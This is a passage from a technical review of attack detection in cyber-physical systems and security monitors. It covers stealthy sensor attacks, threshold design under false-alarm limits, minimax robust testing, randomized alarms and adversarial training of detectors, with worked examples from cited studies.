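The square root of $z$ measures how many standard deviations the residual is from zero. With two sensors and Gaussian noise, the chance that $z$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ is $e^{-\alpha/2}$. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is therefore $-2\ln 0.05 = 5.99$.

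Without the Gaussian assumption, the defender can still use the fact that the average of $z$ is exactly $p$, whatever the distribution, as long as the residual averages zero and has covariance $\Sigma$. A quantity that is never negative can't exceed a large value too often without raising its average. Markov's inequality makes this precise:

$$P(z \ge \alpha) \le \frac{p}{\alpha}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the false-alarm limit $A$ gives $\alpha = p/A$. For two sensors and a 5% limit, the threshold is $2/0.05 = 40$.

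An attacker who controls the sensor readings can choose any residual with $z \le \alpha$ without raising an alarm. Raising the threshold from 5.99 to 40 therefore increases the largest undetected residual from about 2.4 standard deviations to 6.3. Stricter false-alarm limits widen the difference. At 1%, the Gaussian threshold allows about 3.0 standard deviations, and the distribution-free threshold allows 14.1.

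The higher threshold protects against noise that would be strange in a real plant. For false alarms to reach the full 5%, the residual would have to be exactly zero 95% of the time and jump to 6.3 standard deviations the rest of the time. If the noise is Gaussian, a threshold of 40 produces a false alarm about once in 485 million readings instead of once in 20, so the defender gives the attacker much more room and gets almost no practical benefit. But if the noise isn't Gaussian, the same inequality allows the Gaussian threshold a false-alarm rate of up to 33%. Renganathan and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to also use known features of the noise, such as symmetry or a single peak, to justify a lower threshold.

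### From the residual to the state of the plant

To find how far the plant itself can go, control engineers calculate the reachable set, which contains every state that the allowed attacks and noise could produce. A limit on the residual doesn't give this distance directly.

In the tank example, every past bias stayed in the gap, so the gap could grow without limit. But in many systems, past errors fade. Suppose only 90% of the gap carries over to the next step, and the attacker can add at most 6 mm at each step. Then the gap can't exceed $6/(1-0.9) = 60$ mm, however long the attack lasts.

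Fading also changes the worst case for CUSUM. With the earlier threshold of 10 mm and allowance of 2 mm, the greedy attack settles at a gap of 20 mm, but an attack that delays its jump can reach 30 mm. Simulating only the greedy attack would underestimate the danger, which is a good reason to bound the gap over all allowed sequences of biases.

With several variables, finding the exact reachable set takes a lot of computation. Renganathan and colleagues find a small ellipsoid that is certain to contain it by solving a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve reliably. The ellipsoid may include states that no attack can reach, so it can overestimate what an attacker can do. Because some noise distributions have no upper limit, the calculation leaves out the rarest noise values, and its guarantee doesn't cover them. In a simulated system with two state variables, the threshold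 of 40 produced a clearly larger reachable set than the Gaussian threshold. The ellipsoid also grew rapidly as the researchers tightened the false-alarm limit.

*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, Lan and Shang, 2025) proposes a less conservative way to handle unknown noise, covering only distributions close to the noise the defender has recorded. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The defender chooses a maximum distance, and the monitor must stay within the false-alarm limit for every distribution inside it. The method searches for the monitor that meets this requirement with the smallest bound on the reachable set. It adjusts both the overall threshold and how the monitor weights different parts of the residual.

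They tested the design on a simulated system of three connected tanks, with noise that produced large errors more often than Gaussian noise would. The method used 200 noise samples, and the test covered 200,000 time points without attacks:

| False-alarm limit | Wasserstein design | Gaussian design |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.26% | 9.02% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 13.32% |
| 10% | 7.06% | 18.35% |
| 20% | 16.57% | 26.27% |

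The Wasserstein design stayed within every limit, while the Gaussian design exceeded all of them. This comparison measures only false alarms, not how much extra room an attacker gains relative to the Gaussian design. Tighter limits generally enlarged the reachable set here too. The trend wasn't perfectly smooth, because the optimisation problem is not convex and the algorithm may not find the best solution. The test noise came from the same distribution as the samples, which is easier to handle than a plant whose noise has changed.

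### Testing the predictions on a real heater

In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) checked this kind of calculation on a small teaching device with two heaters and two temperature sensors. A controller kept both heaters near 40 °C. The simulated attacker knew the models of the device, controller and monitor, and could read and alter the sensor readings, but had to estimate the controller's internal state before attacking.

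The researchers used a linear model to predict the largest temperature rise an attack could cause undetected, then ran the corresponding attack for 30 minutes. They compared a stateless detector with a stateful one that used a moving average of recent residuals. Both had thresholds that would give a false alarm every 20 readings on average if the noise were Gaussian.

| Detector | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
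|---|---|---|
| Stateful | 4.79 °C | 3.64 °C |
| Stateless | 16.8 °C | about 18.1 °C |

The stateless detector allowed about five times the damage, in line with the results from the water plant and the grid. The predictions were close, but one was too low. A real heater is not perfectly linear, so a defender should leave a safety margin instead of treating the predicted maximum as a guarantee. The device took a reading every second, so the chosen thresholds produced a false alarm about every 20 seconds. Thresholds with a tolerable false-alarm rate would have let the attacker do more damage.

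In both runs, the attack kept the detector's score almost constant at the threshold. No alarm sounded, but normal scores fluctuate, so an operator looking at a graph would have noticed the flat line. The calculated worst case therefore applies to a monitor that checks only whether the score crosses the threshold. A second check on the pattern of scores would force the attacker to imitate normal fluctuations as well, which would probably reduce the damage.

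Two changes to the controller exposed the attack, one of which was adding integral control. The intruder then failed to estimate the controller's state accurately, even after 30 minutes of observation, and the attack raised alarms. But the temperature rose by about 14 °C, compared with 3.64 °C in the corresponding test without integral control. So although integral control limited the lasting effect of attacks on the grid's actuators, it may make sensor attacks worse if the intruder learns the controller's state in some other way.

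The other change added a little random noise inside the controller. The intruder couldn't predict this noise, and the stateless detector raised an alarm almost as soon as the attack began. The noise barely affected normal operation. However, the heater still reached about 58 °C because nobody in the experiment responded to the alarm.

### When the attack leaves no residual

All these bounds depend on the attack affecting the residual. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can avoid this by driving the plant into a dangerous state while reporting the readings the monitor expects. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) show in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* that in a linear system, such an attacker can give the reported readings the same probability distribution as in normal operation. No threshold on the residual can then distinguish the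 attack from normal operation, whatever the false-alarm limit.

How much the defender can detect depends on which parts of the system they can trust. Urbina and colleagues consider the sensors, the actuators and the controller. If any two are trustworthy, the monitor can in principle detect an attack on the third. Trustworthy sensors alone are enough in many plants, though some plants have internal dynamics that let an attacker change the plant's state without affecting the sensor readings. If the defender can trust only the actuators or only the controller, an attack may be completely undetectable.

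Griffioen and colleagues respond by limiting how long an attacker can stay in control. Pumps and valves work at limited speed, so even an undetected attack takes time to make a plant unsafe. Their method calculates a cautious limit on the total time under attack. The defender then regains control often enough to stay within that limit, for example by reloading a trusted copy of the control software at regular intervals.

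The method was applied to a simulated system of four water tanks, where an overflow counted as unsafe. Protecting the system for two out of every four time steps kept the possible attack time within the limit, which guaranteed safety with at least 99% probability, while protecting it for two out of every ten let the possible attack time exceed the limit. No tank overflowed in 1,000 simulated runs with the longest attack time the limit allowed. The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot reach the software that estimates the system's state and raises alarms.

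## Choosing thresholds when the attacker knows them

Suppose a monitor's benign and attack scores are both Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and their means are 0 and 4 respectively. An attacker who knows the monitor can lower any attack's score by 1. The operator sets the threshold to meet a false-alarm limit, then notices the evasion and lowers the threshold by 1 to restore the original detection rate.

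| False-alarm limit | Threshold | Detection rate without evasion | Detection rate with evasion | False-alarm rate after restoring detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 75% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 61% | 24% | 0.33% |

The attacker makes the same change in every row, but it does more damage when the false-alarm limit is stricter. Restoring detection multiplies false alarms by about nine in the first row, eighteen in the second and thirty-three in the third. A Gaussian tail shrinks by a larger factor with each step away from the mean, so lowering the threshold by 1 adds proportionally more false alarms when the threshold starts further out.

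Knowing about the attacker doesn't help this operator, because the false-alarm limit fixes the threshold and there is nothing else to adjust. Operators have more to adjust if they have several readings to weigh or several detectors to tune, or if they are willing to raise some alarms at random.

### The hardest pair to tell apart

The standard way to choose a detector under a false-alarm limit comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Let $\delta(x)$ be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm on event $x$. Benign events follow some distribution $P_0$ in a set $\mathcal{P}_0$, and attacks follow some distribution $P_1$ in a set $\mathcal{P}_1$. The robust version of the problem is

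$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{P_1 \in \mathcal{P}_1} \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[1-\delta(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\delta(x)] \le \alpha \;\text{ for every } P_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0$$

The defender minimises the worst-case share of missed attacks while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$. The min-max training formula did not have this hard constraint on false alarms.

When both distributions are known, the best test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ is high enough. This ratio measures how much more probable the event is under an attack than under normal operation. In their survey *Minimax Robust Detection*, Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) explain that the robust problem often has the same kind of solution. The designer finds the least favourable distributions, the pair (one from each set) that is hardest to tell apart, and uses their likelihood ratio.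 In the Gaussian example, the attacker can place the mean of the attack scores anywhere from 3 to 4, so the least favourable choice is 3.

Peter Huber found the first important solution in 1965. In his model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations can take any value, and the rest follow a known distribution. The minimax test is a likelihood ratio test with the ratio clipped between two fixed values.

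Suppose a monitor takes six readings of each event. Readings average −1 for benign events and +1 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 1, so a reading $y$ has an attack-to-benign likelihood ratio of $e^{2y}$. If one reading in ten may be arbitrary, Huber's test clips each ratio to between about 1/4 and 4. Suppose an attack produces five readings of 1, and the attacker replaces the sixth with −6. Multiplying the unclipped ratios gives $e^{10-12} \approx 0.14$, which favours "benign". Multiplying the clipped ratios gives $4^5/4 = 256$, which strongly favours "attack". Clipping also weakens the evidence from unaltered readings, since each reading of 1 contributes a factor of 4 instead of 7.4.

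Fauß and colleagues show that the least favourable outliers look like ordinary data from the other class. For a monitor, this means an attacker can do more harm with readings that look benign than with extreme values like −6. If the allowed fraction of outliers is large enough, the two least favourable distributions become identical and no test beats guessing. In one of their examples, with two overlapping Gaussian distributions, this happens at about 28%.

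A strict false-alarm limit is also hard to meet when benign data may be contaminated. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of benign events could be anything, that whole fraction might land in the region where the monitor always raises an alarm, so the worst-case false-alarm rate is at least $\varepsilon_0$, however small the region is. An operator with a 1% limit who allows for 10% contamination of benign events can meet the limit only by randomly ignoring most suspicious events. It therefore makes sense to assume much less uncertainty about benign data, which is plentiful, than about attacks.

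Huber's result for a related model didn't cover that case. The model limits the total variation distance, the largest difference that the uncertainty can make to the probability of any event, and Huber assumed the same limit for both classes. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, derives the test for unequal limits $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$. It is again a clipped likelihood ratio. With $l = f_1/f_0$ for the ratio of the assumed densities, the upper clipping point $t_u$ solves

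$$\int_{l > t_u} (f_1 - t_u f_0)\, d\mu = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_0 t_u$$

and a matching equation gives the lower one. In the least favourable pair, a share $\varepsilon_0$ of benign probability moves from where events look most benign to where they look most like attacks, and a share $\varepsilon_1$ of attack probability moves the other way.

The derivation uses a more general result. A test can be minimax for any finite number of observations, or only in the limit as the number grows. Gül proves that when a finite-sample minimax test exists, it is the same as the limiting one, provided that the limiting problem has a unique solution. Designers can therefore solve the limiting problem, which is usually easier, instead of guessing the test's form and then proving it optimal, as Huber did. But a finite-sample minimax test doesn't always exist. For instance, Gül's numerical results indicate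 that only the limiting guarantee is available when the designer knows only bounds on the mean and variance of each class. That guarantee is of little use when a monitor has to classify each event from one or two readings.

### Features the attacker can wipe out

Huber's outliers do not depend on the readings they replace, but an evading attacker starts from a particular attack and adjusts it. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) studies this case for Gaussian features, each of which the attacker can shift by up to $\epsilon$. The minimax rule, which the paper takes from earlier work, ignores any feature whose signal the attacker could erase and reduces the weight of the others.

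They analyze the case where both classes can be manipulated, but the same reasoning applies when only attacks can be. Suppose a monitor has 17 features, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on benign events. On attacks, one feature averages 4 and the other 16 each average 1. The attacker can lower every feature by 1, and the false-alarm limit is 1%.

| Detector | Detection rate without evasion | Detection rate with evasion |
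|---|---|---|
| Best detector for unmodified attacks, using all 17 features | over 99.9% | 42% |
| Minimax detector, using only the strong feature | 95% | 75% |

The sixteen weak features help a lot when nobody manipulates them. But an attacker can remove their signal completely, and a detector that relies on them then loses more than half of its detections. The minimax detector does much better in the worst case, but misses 5% of undisguised attacks.

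Puranik and colleagues think the minimax rule is too pessimistic when the attacker uses less than the full budget. Their alternative estimates the manipulation separately for each event. For each class, it finds the allowed shift that best explains the observation, removes that shift, and measures how far the result lies from the class mean. It then chooses the class with the smaller distance. Under the worst attack, its error rate approaches that of the minimax rule as the number of features grows, and in simulations it did better than the minimax rule against weaker attacks. They measured errors averaged over both classes, so an operator would still have to set a threshold that meets the false-alarm limit and check the detection rate at that threshold.

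### Moving false alarms from one sensor to another

An industrial monitor often has a separate detector for each important sensor. An operator who cares only about the total number of false alarms can choose how to divide them among the detectors. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) choose this division to reduce the damage from stealthy attacks.

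For each monitored sensor $s$, a regression model $f_s$ predicts the reading $y_s$ from the other readings, $y_{-s}$. The detector raises an alarm when the residual $|f_s(y_{-s}) - y_s|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_s$. The attacker knows all the models and thresholds and wants to falsify a critical reading as much as possible, so that the plant's controller reacts to a problem that doesn't exist. If $\tilde{y}$ stands for the readings after tampering and $\bar{s}$ for the critical sensor, the attacker's problem is

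$$\min_{\tilde{y}}\; \tilde{y}_{\bar{s}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde{y}_s - f_s(\tilde{y}_{-s})| \le \tau_s, \quad |\tilde{y}_s - y_s| \le \eta_s, \quad \lVert \tilde{y} - y \rVert_0 \le B$$

The first constraint prevents every detector from raising an alarm. The second limits the change to each reading, and the third limits the attacker to $B$ sensors. An attacker who wants the reading to be too high solves the same problem but maximizes instead of minimizing. The constraints interact, since a false reading from one sensor can make another sensor look abnormal.

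Ghafouri and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers a defender little protection, because the proof relies on an artificial prediction function built to encode a hard graph problem, and real detectors are far simpler. With linear regression, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, which commercial software can often solve quickly. For neural networks, the researchers used repeated linear approximations, which find good attacks but not necessarily the best ones.

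As in the min-max formula, the defender moves first and the attacker replies, an order of play that game theorists call a Stackelberg game. Here the defender chooses the thresholds:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \max_{s}\; D_s(\tilde{y}(\tau)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FA}(\tau) \le \mathrm{FA}(\bar{\tau}) + \gamma$$

$D_s$ is the total falsification of critical sensor $s$ over a set period under the attacker's best reply, and $\mathrm{FA}$ counts false alarms over all detectors. The thresholds $\bar{\tau}$ are the ones the operator would choose without thinking about attacks, and $\gamma$ is the number of extra false alarms the operator will accept. Their algorithm looks for good thresholds step by step:

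1. Start from $\bar{\tau}$ and compute the best stealthy attack on each critical sensor.
2. Lower the threshold slightly for the sensor where an attack does the most damage.
3. Raise the threshold for the sensor where an attack does the least damage, by just enough to cancel the added false alarms.
4. Recompute the attacks, and repeat until the worst damage stops falling.

This method finds a local optimum, so a better set of thresholds may exist. It also compares damage across sensors, so the operator has to put a wrong temperature and a wrong liquid level on a common scale of harm.

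The researchers tried the method on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. They protected five critical readings: the reactor's pressure, level and temperature, and the liquid levels in two other vessels. They trained the detectors on 20 simulated runs of 72 hours each. In a demonstration of the danger, an attack on the sensors pushed the reactor's pressure above its safety limit of 3,000 kPa within two hours.

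Neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression did, but they and ensembles that averaged the two were often much easier to exploit. This seems to conflict with the water-plant experiments, where more accurate models left an attacker less room. A possible explanation is that the attacker has to keep a false reading within $\tau_s$ of the prediction, but can also move the prediction by tampering with the sensors it depends on. A more accurate model allows a lower threshold but may still respond sharply to unusual combinations of readings, which its accuracy on normal data doesn't reveal. The true gap in vulnerability may be wider than the measured one, because the attacks on neural networks came from an approximate search.

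The researchers tested the threshold algorithm only with linear regression, starting from thresholds set to target one hour between false alarms. The most exposed reading was the level in the product stripper, one of the two other vessels, and the least exposed was the reactor's temperature, so the algorithm began by tightening the threshold for the level and loosening the one for the temperature. It eventually reduced the worst damage substantially without increasing the total number of false alarms.

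How much an operator can gain by shifting false alarms between detectors depends on the noise. Suppose five detectors have Gaussian residuals and thresholds at three standard deviations. If the operator switched off four of them and let the fifth produce all the false alarms, its threshold would fall only to 2.47 standard deviations. If damage is proportional to the threshold, this would reduce it by about 18%. Gains can be larger when big residuals are more common than under a Gaussian distribution, because the same extra false alarms then allow a bigger cut in the threshold. Lower thresholds don't stop an attacker from moving the predictions.

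### Raising alarms at random

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it without risking an alarm. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) replaces the threshold with an alarm probability that rises with the action's value to the attacker.

In this classification game, the attacker chooses an action with features $f$ and gains a reward $R(f)$ if no alarm sounds. The defender chooses the alarm probability $c(f)$ for every action, within a false-alarm limit. The attacker knows these probabilities but can't predict whether a particular action will set off the alarm, so the action is worth $(1-c(f))R(f)$ on average.

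Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker to an average of at most $V$. Every action must then satisfy $(1-c(f))R(f) \le V$, and the smallest alarm probability that achieves this is

$$c(f) = \max\left(1 - \frac{V}{R(f)},\; 0\right)$$

Actions worth less than $V$ never raise an alarm. All actions worth more than $V$ give the attacker $V$ on average, because the higher risk of an alarm offsets the extra reward. Any higher alarm probability would waste false alarms on an action that the attacker already has no reason to prefer.

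The defender still has to find the lowest $V$ that the false-alarm limit allows. Lowering $V$ causes more alarms on benign events, so the defender can use bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values.

For example, a monitor for data theft might see only the size of each upload. Benign uploads are spread evenly between 0 and 100 MB, and the attacker's reward is the number of megabytes stolen. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the search starts at $V = 50$, which would raise alarms on 15.3% of benign uploads. That is too many, so it tries 75 (3.4%) and then 87.5 (0.8%). Since 87.5 is within the limit, the search then tries lower values and settles at about 86. A 100 MB upload then raises an alarm 14% of the time and a 90 MB upload 4% of the time. Anything above 100 MB always raises an alarm, which adds no false alarms because no benign upload is that large.

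| False-alarm limit | Attacker's gain, fixed threshold | Attacker's average gain, random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 MB | 95.6 MB |
| 1% | 99 MB | 86 MB |
| 10% | 90 MB | 59 MB |

Both monitors raise the same number of false alarms, but the random one does better because it spreads them over a wider range of large uploads instead of concentrating them on the very largest. But under strict false-alarm limits, neither does much to stop an attacker whose uploads look normal.

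### Learning the alarm probabilities

The formula works only if the defender can see exactly what the attacker did, but a monitor may record only a total. If an employee and an intruder both upload files from the same computer within an hour, the hourly figure includes both. Petrova and colleagues first solved this harder version by dividing the feature space into a grid and using a linear programme to find the best alarm probability for each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so the grid soon becomes too coarse or too large to use.

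Their second method trains a neural network $c_\theta$ to output the alarm probability. Each round first estimates the attacker's best action $f_a$ against the current network. It then adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log c_\theta(f)\right] + \lambda\,(\Phi(c_\theta) - \phi)$$

The expectation is over the observations $f$ that the action $f_a$ might produce when mixed with normal activity, so the first term rewards the network for raising an alarm on that action. $\Phi(c_\theta)$ is the network's false-alarm rate and $\phi$ is the limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. It rises while the false-alarm rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it.

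Training produces many networks, some with false-alarm rates above the limit. The final detector can still use one of these by choosing at random, for each event, between it and a network below the limit. Suppose one network has a false-alarm rate of 3% and limits the attacker's gain to 70, while another has a rate of 9% and limits the gain to 46. Choosing the first network with probability two-thirds meets a 5% limit exactly and holds the average gain to at most 62. The gain may be lower, because the attacker doesn't know which network will be used and can't tailor the action to it.

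In tests on artificial data where the monitor could see the attacker's action, the learned detector with 20 features let the attacker gain about 6% more than the near-optimal solution did. The grid method was already more than 15% worse with five features. When benign activity hid the action, the learned detector's average false-alarm rate on new data ranged from 4.8% to 5.5%, against a limit of 5%, so training the detector to meet the limit doesn't guarantee that it will.

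The researchers also tested the method on 20,000 real queries to the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. An intruder can hide stolen data in these queries. The monitor grouped queries by domain over 20-second windows and used three features: total length, total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and the number of special symbols. The attacker's reward was total length times total entropy, a rough measure of the data stolen. All detectors had a false-alarm limit of 5%.

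| Detector | Attacker's best average gain |
|---|---|
| Trained against the attacker | 58.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 |

The attacker could gain 46% more against the best ordinary detector than against the trained one. The attacker evaded the trained detector about 40% of the time and principal component analysis 51% of the time, calculated by dividing each gain by the full reward of the chosen action. The trained detector also led the attacker to choose a less ambitious action. This is good evidence that detectors should take the attacker's aims into account, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from randomness, because the trained detector was both random and designed for the attacker's reward function, while the ordinary ones were neither.

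### If the operator has misjudged the attacker

These methods assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption for a plant whose operator switches between several thresholds at random. The operator lists possible kinds of attacker with different goals and gives each kind a probability. One kind can have no goal, to represent the case where nobody is attacking. The operator then solves a linear programme to find how often to use each threshold, balancing false alarms against the expected damage.

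A small example with one known attacker shows why switching between thresholds can help. Suppose a tight threshold allows undetected damage of 4 and causes one false alarm a day, while a loose threshold allows damage of 10 and causes one false alarm every ten days. The attacker must choose the attack's size without knowing which threshold is in force, and gains nothing if an alarm sounds. If the operator uses the loose threshold 40% of the time, a small attack always succeeds and does damage of 4, while a large attack succeeds 40% of the time and so also does damage of 4 on average. The operator holds average damage to the same level as the tight threshold would, but with 0.64 false alarms a day instead of one.

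The 40% figure is right only if the operator knows how much damage each attack would do. If the tight threshold allows damage of only 1, the attacker will always try the large attack and do an average damage of 4. An operator who knew this would use the loose threshold only 10% of the time and limit the average damage to 1. Listing several kinds of attacker guards against such mistakes only if the list includes the right one. Umsonst and colleagues suggest basing the list on a formal risk assessment, which at least makes the operator write down which parts of the plant an attacker might target.

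When the attacker's gain isn't simply the defender's loss, two options can be equally attractive to the attacker even though one harms the defender far more. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) distinguishes an optimistic solution, where the attacker picks the less harmful option, from a pessimistic one, where the attacker picks the more harmful option. A cautious operator should use the pessimistic solution, since the attacker may pick either.

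### Benign data from a sample

The calculations also treat the distribution of benign events as known. An operator has only a sample of past events, and a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on that sample has roughly an even chance of giving a higher rate on new events. Petrova and colleagues had this problem with their grid method, which fitted the benign sample so closely that it could exceed the false-alarm limit on new data from the same source. They smoothed the sample to reduce the effect.

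*VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, uses a rule that provides a guarantee. The operator sorts $n$ benign scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score with rank

$$k = \min\left\{ r : \sum_{i=r}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \le \delta \right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm limit and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it because of an unlucky sample. With 1,000 benign scores, a 1% limit and a 5% chance of failure, the rule picks the fifth-highest score as the threshold, so only four scores lie above it, where a naive choice would allow ten. Stricter limits require more data. For the same chance of failure, the rule requires at least 299 benign scores for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer, it can't give a threshold.

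The guarantee covers only benign events from the same population as the sample. In the random-alarm game, a change in that population would also change the best value of $V$. If benign uploads became larger, the old alarm probabilities would produce more false alarms than the limit allows.

### If the attacker can look first or try again

Randomizing the threshold works only while the outcome stays secret. If an intruder in the plant with two thresholds could find out which one was in force, they would do damage of 4 on tight days and 10 on loose days, an average of 6.4. The operator would do better to keep the tight threshold all the time. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* analyses this kind of attacker. Reconnaissance reveals the complete configuration before the attack, and the defender chooses a single configuration with no randomness. Umsonst and colleagues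 argue that their threshold is hard to discover because it affects only the alarm and leaves no trace in the sensor data. That argument doesn't cover an intruder who can read the monitor's settings.

Repeated attempts are a more common problem. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a randomized detector catches an attack with probability $p$, the chance that it catches all of $N$ independent attempts is only $p^N$. A detector that catches each attack 95% of the time stops 20 attempts in a row only 36% of the time. A deterministic detector gives the same answer every time, so repeating an identical attack gains nothing.

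They tested this on image classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image, the random version was less robust in every setting tested than a version that reused the same noise every time. Against a single, carefully designed attack, the fixed version usually did about as well as the random one. The exception was a defence that uses an image-generating model to remove an attacker's changes. Its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, but alternating between two patterns brought it back to 83%.

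How well the upload monitor works depends on what happens after an alarm. A 100 MB upload gets through 86% of the time. If an alarm only blocks the upload, the attacker can send it again and will soon have all 100 MB, slightly more than the fixed threshold would have allowed. If an alarm leads someone to close the account, the attacker risks losing everything, as the game assumes. Umsonst and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a strong one that mostly favours the defender.

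An operator can make retries less useful by drawing the random outcome once per account or per day instead of once per attempt. But uploads of 86 MB never raise an alarm under the optimal probabilities, so a patient attacker can still take that much every day. To catch this attacker, the monitor would have to keep a running total across days, as the stateful tests do for a plant's residuals.

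## Adversarial training of detectors

Adversarial training changes the scores a detector produces, whereas resetting thresholds and randomising alarms work with the existing scores. It trains the detector on the worst allowed manipulations of its training examples, and recomputes those manipulations as the detector changes. In the min-max formula, a search approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training does the outer minimisation.

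### The training loop

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, adapted the min-max formula to malware detectors. Their training loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples, some malicious and some benign.
2. For each malicious example, search the perturbation set for the version on which the current detector has the highest loss.
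3. Put these versions in the batch in place of the originals, and leave the benign examples alone.
4. Adjust the detector's weights slightly to reduce the average loss on the batch.
5. Repeat with new batches until the detector stops improving.

Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update. If the search finds the true worst version and the loss is smooth, a small step that reduces the loss on that version also reduces the worst-case loss. In practice the search is approximate, so the theorem motivates the update but doesn't guarantee that it works. Each update changes the detector's weak points, so training has to recompute the manipulations.

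For continuous features, the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how each feature affects the loss, so each feature moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any feature that has passed its limit to that limit.

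Suppose a linear detector computes $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ and raises an alarm when $f$ reaches 0.5. An attack with features (0.8, 0.4) scores 1.2, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. With the logistic loss $L = \ln(1+e^{-f})$, a lower score means a higher loss, so the search lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first step gives (0.6, 0.6), which scores 0.6. The second would give (0.4, 0.8), which exceeds the 0.3 limit on each feature, so the projection brings the features back to (0.5, 0.7). The score is now 0.3, and the detector raises no alarm. This is the worst case for a linear detector, because both features have moved as far as they can in the direction that lowers the score. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the features change, so the search needs more steps and may miss the worst case.

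The weight update then uses the manipulated attack $x'$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1 - \sigma(f))\,x'$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the event is an attack. At a score of 0.3 this estimate is 0.57. With $\eta = 1$, the weights change from (2, −1) to about (2.21, −0.70), and a matching update adds a constant 0.43 to every score. A real batch would include benign examples that push the other way. Following the attack alone makes the effect easier to see:

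| Event | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack (0.8, 0.4) | 1.20 | 1.91 |
| Manipulated attack (0.5, 0.7) | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| A benign event (0.5, 0.6) | 0.40 | 1.11 |

After the update, both the manipulated attack and the benign event raise alarms at the old threshold of 0.5. If the operator raises the threshold above 1.11 to remove the false alarm, the manipulated attack escapes again.

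### Why detectors pay in false alarms

Image classifiers usually train on manipulated examples of every class, whereas Al-Dujaili and colleagues manipulate only the malware. For a batch of $s$ examples, of which the first $r$ are malicious, the detector minimises

$$\frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{\bar{x} \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, 1) + \sum_{i=r+1}^{s} L(\theta, x_i, 0)\right]$$

where $S(x_i)$ contains the allowed versions of $x_i$. The inner maximum applies only to the attacks, so training extends the alarm region around each attack towards feature values that look benign. Only the benign examples that happen to lie there push back. New benign events that land in the extended region become false alarms.

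In tests on Windows programs, the training method that gave the most protection raised the false-alarm rate from 8.2% to 11.8%, a 44% increase. It also cut the share of unmodified malware that the detector missed from 8.1% to 5.7%. Because these two changes nearly cancelled out, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points and didn't reveal the rise in false alarms.

Any detector can look more robust if it raises more alarms, so a fair comparison has to give every detector the same false-alarm rate. After training, the defender scores a separate set of benign events, resets the threshold to meet the limit, and then measures detection. The defender also has to rerun the attacks with the new threshold, because a search that stopped as soon as it got below the old one might have been able to lower the score much further.

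*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), a comparison of network intrusion detectors, points out that the test set must contain benign traffic. Without it, every alarm is correct, so the test cannot distinguish a robust detector from one that flags everything.

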